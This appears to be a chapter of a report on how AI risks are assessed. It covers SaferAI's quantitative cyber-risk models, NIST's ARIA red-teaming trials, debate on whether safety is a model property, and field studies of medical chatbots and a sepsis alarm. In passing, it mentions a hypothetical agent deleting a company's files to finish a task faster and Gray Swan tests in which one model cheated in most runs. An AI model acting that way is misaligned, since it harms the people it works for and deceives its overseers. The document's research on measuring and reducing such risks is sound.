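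It isn't obvious how finely to break down an estimate. Narrow questions are easier to match with a particular test, and they show which stage of an attack matters most. But they can leave out routes to harm that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question. In a discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter argued that experts would do better if the modellers described the AI system and asked only for its effect on yearly damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that older research supports breaking estimates down, but conceded that multiplying the answers together might lose the benefit. It hopes to try both methods on the same scenario. Until it does, the main argument for the detailed method is that outsiders can see which number they disagree with.

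In the third step, the modellers estimate each value for a world where AI gives attackers little or no help. This baseline comes from police reports, security companies' figures and past cases. The modellers need it to measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do, or in expected harm, when that person uses AI instead of existing means.

The data are poor, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. An expert therefore reviews each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by replacing three of the twelve probabilities in a model with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, but it shows that this reviewer was checking the figures and could recognise errors of that size.

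### From test scores to probabilities

In the fourth step, the modellers pick a benchmark as the key risk indicator for each value in the risk model. Other possible indicators are the results of red-team exercises, counts of incidents, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare people working with and without AI. Murray and colleagues regard red-team exercises and uplift studies as more comprehensive, but these are expensive and each covers only the model tested. Reports of AI incidents were still too scarce when they wrote. They chose benchmarks mostly because they are cheap and can be rerun on every new model.

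A suitable benchmark has to be relevant to the attack, respected by researchers, and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks. The team also wanted fixed scoring and realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty. It examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

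Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive someone, although several of the nine scenarios depend on deception. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An expert estimating how much AI helps with phishing therefore has to guess a model's persuasive ability from its performance on technical puzzles. This part of the risk model links the test to the harm no better than a capability threshold would, though the modellers have at least stated the link.

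In the fifth step, the modellers turn scores into probabilities. There are no data on how an AI system's Cybench score relates to a criminal's chances of success, so the modellers ask experts. They take about five tasks of increasing difficulty from the benchmark. For each one, the experts suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate how likely a certain type of attacker with full access to that system would be to succeed at a certain stage of the attack.

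The team uses a version of structured expert elicitation called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then compare their reasons in a discussion led by skilled forecasters. Finally, they make new estimates alone, and the modellers combine them. Asking experts to set their own range and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence.

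Suppose experts estimate that the third step of the invented attack has a 0.1 probability of success without AI, 0.15 with a system that can solve the second task, and 0.3 with a system that can solve the fourth. The yearly damage would then be $45 million, $67.5 million and $135 million. For a system that can solve the third task but not the fourth, a straight line between the last two estimates gives a probability of 0.225 and damage of about $101 million. With this mapping, a developer can test a new model and look up the estimated damage without consulting the experts again.

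Building the mapping is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The one scenario they estimated, ransomware attacks on small companies, had ten factors and five difficulty levels, which could mean 50 sets of estimates per expert in each of two rounds. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This shortcut is sensible because even a perfect AI system can increase the total by no more than 18% by improving such a step.

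For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to give an estimate as each one. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

### Combining uncertain estimates

The sixth step is to combine the estimates into a total for the scenario. Multiplying everyone's best guesses gives the wrong total when the uncertainty is lopsided. In the invented attack, suppose the third step is equally likely to have a probability of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3. The damage is then $9 million, $45 million or $135 million, and the average is $63 million. Using only the middle value gives $45 million, which understates the expected damage by 29%.

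Monte Carlo simulation repeats the same calculation with many possible values for each uncertain factor. A computer picks a value for each factor at random, giving more weight to values the expert considered likely. It multiplies them, records the damage, and starts again with new values. After many repetitions, the modellers have a range of totals and can report the average or the share above $1 billion.

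Murray and colleagues take all the values in each repetition from the same expert. Suppose an optimist gives two attack steps probabilities of 0.2 each and a pessimist gives them 0.6 each. Averaging the experts at each step and then multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Multiplying each expert's own probabilities first gives 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The second method is better here because someone who expects attackers to do well at one step often expects them to do well at the next, and the overall probability should reflect that.

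The range of totals shows how unsure the experts are about the average damage in a year, not how much worse a bad year could be than a normal one. If most attacks do little damage but a few are disastrous, the method will probably underestimate the total, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

They also assume, for simplicity, that the number of attackers doesn't depend on how well the attack works. In the invented case, doubling the third step's success rate also doubles the average return on an attempt. If this attracted 50 more groups, the damage would reach $135 million instead of $90 million. To include this effect, SaferAI would have to ask experts for more estimates, which might be poor. But leaving it out amounts to assuming that the effect is zero.

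### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues estimated the damage in each scenario at three levels of AI capability. The baseline assumes that AI provides no help. The "state of the art" level represents the best systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench and the leading agent on BountyBench completed 12.5%. At "saturation", an AI system reliably completes every task on both benchmarks.

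The table compares the state-of-the-art level with the baseline. The number in parentheses is the attacker's level on RAND's scale.

| Scenario | Expected yearly damage | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (1) | Higher, with the largest increase | Higher |
| Data theft and extortion (2) | Higher | No improvement |
| Stealing and selling login details (2) | Higher | Higher |
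| Denial of service (3) | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small companies (3) | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies (3) | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure (4) | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure (4) | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage (5) | Lower | No improvement |

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further at saturation. No single factor explained the increases. In data theft, AI led to many more attacks but didn't improve an attack's chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker wasn't the largest influence in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would bring more police attention. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

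The two decreases are strange, since an attacker can always choose not to use AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also traced the decreases partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Such ranges lower the average when a few very large losses account for much of the damage.

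The effect can be large. The team's formula for the average of an uncertain quantity is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the lowest loss is $1 million, the most likely $2 million and the highest $27 million, the average is $6 million. If an estimator lowers the highest loss to $3 million and changes nothing else, the average falls to $2 million, and AI appears to have reduced the damage by two-thirds. The lower figures for espionage and large-company ransomware are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful. The same fault may also have hidden some of the increase elsewhere.

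Small-company ransomware is the only scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated. Their probabilities differed by 6% or less on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human figure, or about one thirty-seventh. The human experts' actual estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The phishing result and most of the others come only from simulated experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

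The human estimates also give a realistic example of how equal gains on two tests can imply different changes in risk. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that the expected damage depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores. The experts may have found BountyBench's real software flaws more informative than Cybench's competition puzzles. The five BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty, so that moving up one task represented a bigger improvement.

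SaferAI also looked for bottlenecks by calculating how much each step contributes to the improbability of a successful attack. The measure is the negative logarithm of the step's probability, as a share of the total for all steps. In the invented attack, the first step accounts for 3%, the second for 22% and the third for 74%. In the ransomware model without AI, attackers had more trouble gaining higher permissions on a computer than moving from it to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, the order was reversed. A company that had planned its defences around the old order might do better to put more effort into stopping intruders from spreading through its network.

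Some of the assumptions exaggerate the danger. The models assume that defences stay constant while attackers improve, and that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Because the second assumption leaves out the developer's safeguards, the nine models don't yet resolve the problem the modellers themselves raised about thresholds. Murray and colleagues omitted the safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers could still get round those of 2025. They say a factor for access would be simple to add. The $56 million calculation above shows roughly how it would work, but someone would still have to estimate what share of attackers a safeguard stops.

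Nobody has yet compared the results with actual incidents. However, one model predicts that groups that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them will attack much more often once AI saturates BountyBench, and security companies could check this. An increase wouldn't prove the model right, since defences and criminal habits would have changed in the meantime, but the lack of a visible increase would count against it.

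Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total cyber risk from an AI system, which is what a developer would want to know before a release. The two benchmarks will eventually stop being useful, because the risk models can't distinguish a system that solves everything on both from a much more capable one. When the commenter on SaferAI's post argued that benchmark scores reveal little about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. It is now working on other indicators, including simulated networks and records of incidents.

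The method has been seriously tested only in cybersecurity. SaferAI is applying it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and is developing a more qualitative approach to loss of control. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for biased decisions or disruption to jobs, where harm builds up gradually and often involves no attacker.

### Broad bands and attack costs

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, gives more weight to covering every hazard than to estimating a few scenarios precisely. Probabilistic risk assessment is the approach that nuclear regulators adopted after WASH-1400. Murray and colleagues describe an AI version in which assessors go through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do). They look for hazards in each category and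 use fault and event trees to trace pathways from those hazards. They also consider what could make a problem spread or grow, such as an attacker who exploits it.

For the likelihood of a scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

If the three values were 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, the result would be 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000. The assessors place this figure in a broad band of likelihood rather than report it as exact. They also place the harm in a band of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and then read the risk from a ten-level scale.

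Broad bands suit quantities that nobody can estimate closely, and they take much less time than an eight-week study. But they can hide changes that matter. If one band covered damage from $10 million to $100 million, the invented attack would stay in it when its yearly damage doubled from $45 million to $90 million, and a developer wouldn't see the difference between helping with the easy step and helping with the hard one. Starting from a taxonomy protects better against overlooking a type of hazard, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. For a system that nobody has assessed before, it would make sense to start with the taxonomy and the bands, and keep detailed estimates for the scenarios that rank highest.

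In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measure cost instead of probability. They collected a set of representative attacks, using more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and incident data from Google and its security company Mandiant. They also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. According to the summary by Murray and colleagues, a stage is a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. The evaluators then assess how much AI reduces the cost of the bottlenecks.

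Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $5,000 for the first stage, $25,000 for the second and $70,000 for the third. An AI system that halves the cost of the first stage saves the attacker 2.5%, while one that halves the cost of the third saves 35%. With the 35% saving, an attacker with $1 million could pay for 15 attacks instead of 10. Cost therefore gives a fairly direct idea of how AI might change the number of attacks, which experts estimate separately in SaferAI's method.

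Murray and colleagues accept that cost may be a simpler measure of uplift, but they prefer probability because it is easier to combine across steps and applies to more kinds of risk. Estimating cost, by contrast, requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. The choice of measure can also change which step looks most important. Sending a deceptive email costs almost nothing and usually fails, so it may be the step in an attack that is least likely to succeed and still fall well below the 10% cutoff for cost. The two measures agree more closely if the cost includes all the failed attempts. If an attempt costs $50 and works once in 1,000 tries, a success costs $50,000 on average, and an AI system that doubles the success rate halves that cost.

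## The case for studying AI systems where they are used

SaferAI's modellers asked experts to estimate how much an AI system would help an attacker, because hardly anyone had watched attackers use one. Researchers don't know much more about ordinary use. They can score a medical chatbot on thousands of questions without finding out whether patients describe their symptoms fully, believe the answers, or see a doctor when they should. On the sociotechnical view, harm comes from an AI system together with its users and the organisation around it, so evaluators have to study all three together.

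Safety engineers in other fields already assess systems for the settings where they are used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, and give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety is the usual concern with large language models. Researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever its users have in mind.

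An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argues that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm. Its main analogy is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. People blamed the broken levee, which led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths. The example suggests that anyone who looks only at the levee will miss other repairs that could save lives. Work on single components can still help, since a stronger levee would have kept out a lot of water.

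The essay also discusses people who came to harm while using chatbots. Developers train models to refuse certain content, but users hold much longer conversations than developers expect, which weakens the effect of the training. Carmakers similarly have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of a car, even if the contract forbids it.

The Knight Institute essay criticises inability arguments for starting from a model's capability and then deriving a route to harm, and argues that it is better to start from the harm. SaferAI's modellers also start from a harmful scenario. They then ask technical experts for numbers, whereas the essay recommends that policymakers map the organisations involved and bring in outsiders who understand the harm.

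### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, focusing mainly on misuse. The text of a phishing email (one that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment) can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which is not in the model's input. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

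Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive business email comes from a scammer, and scammers word their requests exactly as everyone else does. Any refusal rule would then turn away 999 honest users for every scammer it stopped. A more intelligent model wouldn't improve this ratio, because nothing in the request distinguishes scammers from honest users. An email scanner can do better because it can check the link in the scam email.

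Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. They would still have red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test models, but mainly to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model might discover a danger it couldn't fix. It would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

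They also want assessors to judge a release by its marginal risk over existing models and other technologies. In 2024, they and their colleagues found that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. Assessors need to repeat the comparison as models improve, and the result for software flaws is the most likely to have changed.

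The choice of baseline can make marginal risk misleading. If ten successive models each raise the yearly damage from some crime by 5% over the previous one, each release looks minor, but the damage ends up 63% higher. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the world before the first model, avoids this problem. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the site that carries the essay, objected that a company may have good reasons to make its product safer than the internet already is. Marginal risk measures how much harm a safeguard could prevent, but a company may also care whether its own product was involved.

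Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally gave non-consensual intimate images as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the text, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails.

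With that correction, lack of context is no longer enough to rule out a defence inside the model, because such a defence can still be worthwhile if mistaken refusals do little damage and the harm is serious. Cullen O'Keefe takes a similar position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), replying that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Developers can also supply some of the missing context, for example by checking that a user who asks about dangerous viruses works at a laboratory or, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, by looking back over the hundreds of queries that one account has made.

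Other readers asked what happens if a model does something malicious that nobody requested. One wrote that the essay confuses the claim that a model's properties can't ensure safety with the claim that they can't endanger it. This objection seems right. The phishing argument works because the harmful intention belongs to the user and the model can't see it. If an agent deletes a company's files to finish a task sooner, no user intended the harm, and the agent may do the same for every other customer. The essay does say that its argument applies less strongly outside misuse.

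Even then, the damage depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent that can read files but not change them can't delete anything, however it behaves. A company therefore needs to know both how often the agent misbehaves, which depends partly on the model, and what its permissions would let it damage.

### Users, organisations and wider effects

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a three-layer framework for evaluating safety. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) summarises the framework as adding human interaction and systemic effects to the usual tests of capability.

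The benefits agency from the earlier example shows how the layers differ. At the capability layer, its classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. At the interaction layer, evaluators would watch the caseworkers, who may check each flag carefully in January but approve most of them unread by June. At the systemic layer, honest people might hear about the wrong flags and stop applying for benefits. They would not appear in the agency's records, so even a perfect count of wrongly stopped payments would leave them out.

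Systemic effects can also come from many organisations using the same system. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening tool, and each tool independently rejects 10% of good applicants by mistake. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same tool, and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is one in ten. The average number of mistaken rejections and each tool's score are the same in both cases, but in the second case a tenth of good applicants can't get a job from any of these employers.

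Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, divide the effects of AI systems in a similar way. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. In their account, benchmarks answer first-order questions, such as how often a system gives the right answer, but evaluators need to study people at work to find out whether AI assistants improve the quality of their work, or how productivity gains will change different kinds of jobs.

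*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a workplace study in which researchers observed workers using a generative AI tool. The researchers found that the workers took on more kinds of work, juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, and had more intense and fragmented days. A manager who saw only capability scores might have expected the tool to free up staff time. A benchmark couldn't have measured what happened, because the staff and their managers decided what to do with any time the tool saved.

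Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to first agree with the people affected on what the system should change, and estimate what would happen without it. Red teams then look for ways the system can fail, and field tests measure how often it fails in regular use. In the formula for expected harm, red teaming finds situations where p is high, and field testing helps estimate q.

### NIST's ARIA trials

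NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA, puts this into practice by testing each application in three ways. Model testing uses fixed prompts, red teaming has people try to break the application's rules, and field testing has people make ordinary requests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

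The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. NIST asked red teamers to make a chatbot reveal the plot of a television series, which represented private or dangerous information. A meal planner that ignored dietary restrictions represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and a travel planner that invented landmarks represented confident falsehoods in general. There were few fixed prompts. The meal planner, for example, got eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one for a cook with nut allergies and one that asked for them "the more raw, the better".

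According to Greenberg and colleagues, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their impressions of the applications, and trained annotators labelled the conversations. NIST converted these impressions and labels to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable for its purpose. The table gives the published scores for three applications.

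| Source of the score | Travel planner | TV summaries | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Red teamers' own ratings | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testers' own ratings | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns don't rank the applications, because each application did different tasks. Within each column, the results from the fixed prompts differed from those of the conversations with people. The fixed prompts made the travel planner look much less risky than the field tests did, and the meal planner look much riskier. If the fixed prompts had always erred in the same direction, evaluators could have added a safety margin, but no single margin would correct both errors.

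Greenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the application may have performed poorly on scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The first explanation could account for the users' low ratings, but not for why the annotators also scored the field conversations much better than the scripted ones.

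To get the overall score, NIST averages the annotators' and testers' scores within each of the three kinds of test and takes the highest average. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from the fixed prompts, the part of the exercise most like a benchmark. Taking the highest average is cautious, but it lets a small and unreliable sample outweigh the evidence from users.

Judging the conversations was difficult too. When NIST's annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times, about 15% of the total. Those rules were about hamburgers and television plots, and annotators would probably find it harder to agree on whether a chemistry answer had gone too far.

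The substitutes also limit what the trials can show about serious misuse. A developer can give a chatbot a one-line instruction not to reveal a television plot, while safeguards against help with weapons usually involve special training and separate filters. An application could therefore reveal the plot but still refuse to help with weapons. Red teamers seeking a plot also have less reason to persist than a criminal with money at stake.

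*Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how, in 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired organisations that had already deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. Testing a deployed application directly avoids the need for a substitute task, but the results come too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

NIST describes ARIA as a way to understand applications and improve future standards. GovCIO Media & Research notes in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that ARIA isn't a certification programme. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind, which could help other organisations run their own.

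### FRAME's proposal for larger trials

Schwartz and Waters want to do something similar with thousands of people. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University, would give remote participants realistic tasks and let them use commercial AI systems however they liked. The participants would report when they got confused, worked around an answer, or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same tasks, and human reviewers and an AI model would classify both sets of sessions using the same rules.

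Comparing the two sets should show how much of the result depends on the users. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 11% of scripted sessions. Experienced dispatchers at a transport company catch four-fifths of these mistakes, so 2.2% of sessions end with an uncorrected mistake. New staff catch one-fifth, which leaves 8.8%. The company could use the system with experienced staff and require a second check for new staff, a decision it couldn't make from the 11% alone.

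Schwartz and Waters call the variation in how people use AI "user entropy", and think benchmark designers wrongly treat it as noise. Their proposal, FRAME, would measure it, but only in people who know they are being studied. A paid participant routing an imaginary shipment may check the AI's answers more carefully than a tired dispatcher would, or less carefully because nothing depends on the result. FRAME is still a plan, so the best argument for it is that it would produce evidence nobody currently has.

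### What incident records show

Records of past incidents don't have this problem, because the harm happened to real people. CSET used reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, to identify six mechanisms by which deployment leads to harm. It warns that measures aimed only at models are especially likely to miss two of them: failures of human oversight, and integration harms, which arise from the way an organisation fits a system into its work. If caseworkers at the benefits agency approved flags without reading the files, that would be a failure of oversight. If a rule stopped a payment automatically after every flag, the resulting harm would be an integration harm, because the classifier would be performing as its test report described.

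CSET also found that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems, and policies that use computing power to decide which models are dangerous would not cover these systems.

The finding is about reported incidents, and the number of reports depends on how dangerous a system is, how often people use it, and how likely they are to notice and report the harm. The invented figures below show how much difference use and reporting can make.

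| | Simple classifier | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases of harm | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | 20% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 10 |

The agent is 100 times as dangerous per use, but the database has twice as many reports about the classifier. The bias could also run in the other direction, because journalists like stories about famous chatbots, while someone who loses a benefit payment may never learn that software was involved. A criminal who uses AI to write a convincing email has good reason to hide it. Nobody knows the reporting rates well enough to correct for these biases, so the weak correlation is poor evidence of how dangerous each use is.

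This objection applies much less to CSET's policy advice. If simple systems have harmed many people, a law that applies only to the most powerful models will not cover those harms, even if each use of a powerful model is far more dangerous.

The correlation may also become stronger. Older systems mostly produced a score or text, and someone else decided how to use it, so the organisation had a large influence on the harm. The agents of 2026 can run programs, use accounts and send messages, so they can take some of the harmful steps themselves. Records of earlier incidents also can't include harms that no system was yet able to cause.

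Capability still doesn't determine how often an agent misbehaves. In Gray Swan's tests, one of the newest models almost never cheated and another cheated in most of its runs. Capability may mainly affect how much damage an agent can do when it misbehaves. An agent that can't get into a company's payroll system will do no harm there however often it tries, while a more capable one might need only one attempt. For agents like these, CSET's weak correlation describes the past, and developers shouldn't take it as a reason to skip capability tests.

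### The price of waiting for evidence from use

Field evidence arrives slowly. NIST released the plan for the ARIA pilot in May 2024 and the results in November 2025. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) recounts that the organisers of a public exercise in October 2024 chose their red teamers from the pilot's top scorers, so some of the testing had finished at least a year before the results came out. A developer who waited a year for such results would often be reading about a model it had already replaced. Incident reports and feedback buttons are slow too, and Schwartz and Waters add that they suffer from survivorship bias, because people who give up on a tool stop sending feedback about it.

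Results from different places are also hard to compare. At the benefits agency, the same classifier stopped payments to five times as many honest people without a review as with one. Two research teams that each studied one of these arrangements could reach very different conclusions, and another agency wouldn't know which result applied to it unless both teams had recorded how staff handled flags. FRAME's common rules for describing sessions are meant to solve this problem, but they would also make the trials more like a standard test and lose some local detail.

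Rare disasters are the hardest harms to study in use. Suppose 1,000 people use a system ten times each and nothing seriously harmful happens. The true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 sessions, which would mean 30,000 a year in a product with 100 million annual sessions. No responsible researcher would run a trial until it produced a harm that might kill thousands of people at once. Evaluators can test some of the steps, for example by observing whether novices correctly follow laboratory instructions with a harmless microbe, but they need a model of the pathway to connect those steps to an attack.

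## Whether test scores predict what happens in use

To learn whether a test score predicts what happens when people use a system, researchers have to measure both, and few studies have. The best ones come from medicine and biology, and most tested models that companies have since replaced.

A buyer choosing between two systems needs scores that rank them correctly, while a developer deciding whether to release one needs scores that give roughly the right failure rate.

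### Medical advice from chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

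The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
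|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Higher than people using a model | No significant difference |

The control group, who didn't use chatbots, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, even though the chatbots could identify such conditions. If a third of the people with chatbots succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

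Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where information got lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added any more symptoms. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

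More information was lost after the chatbot replied. At most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. In people's final answers, 39% of the conditions were right, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

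The scores also didn't reliably predict how the models would rank in use. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one in the largest share of conversations, and the people using it then named the fewest. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but the scores would still have told a buyer little about how the models compared in use.

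Two common kinds of test also failed to predict how well people did with the models. The team took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The team then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user in safety tests. A newer model may imitate patients better, but evaluators would have to compare it with real people to know.

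The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully than someone paid £2.25 to read about one. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones do better on some medical questions, but two studies of them didn't include users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, although all three sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how often models appear to make this mistake. A model that already names the right condition 95% of the time has little room to improve on that measure, so better medical knowledge alone probably won't close the gap that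 Bean and colleagues found.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Hospitals have a longer history of comparing a developer's figures with results in use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

From 2021, independent researchers tested the model on other patients and found that it often worked poorly. They usually measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

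Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A model can therefore score better by flagging these patients without giving the doctor new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and got 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's figures were a good guide to what outsiders would find. The old version, running silently on the same patients, got 0.65 to 0.84.

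They were a less complete guide to what working with the alarm would be like. The table shows each health system's results with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that sets off the alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

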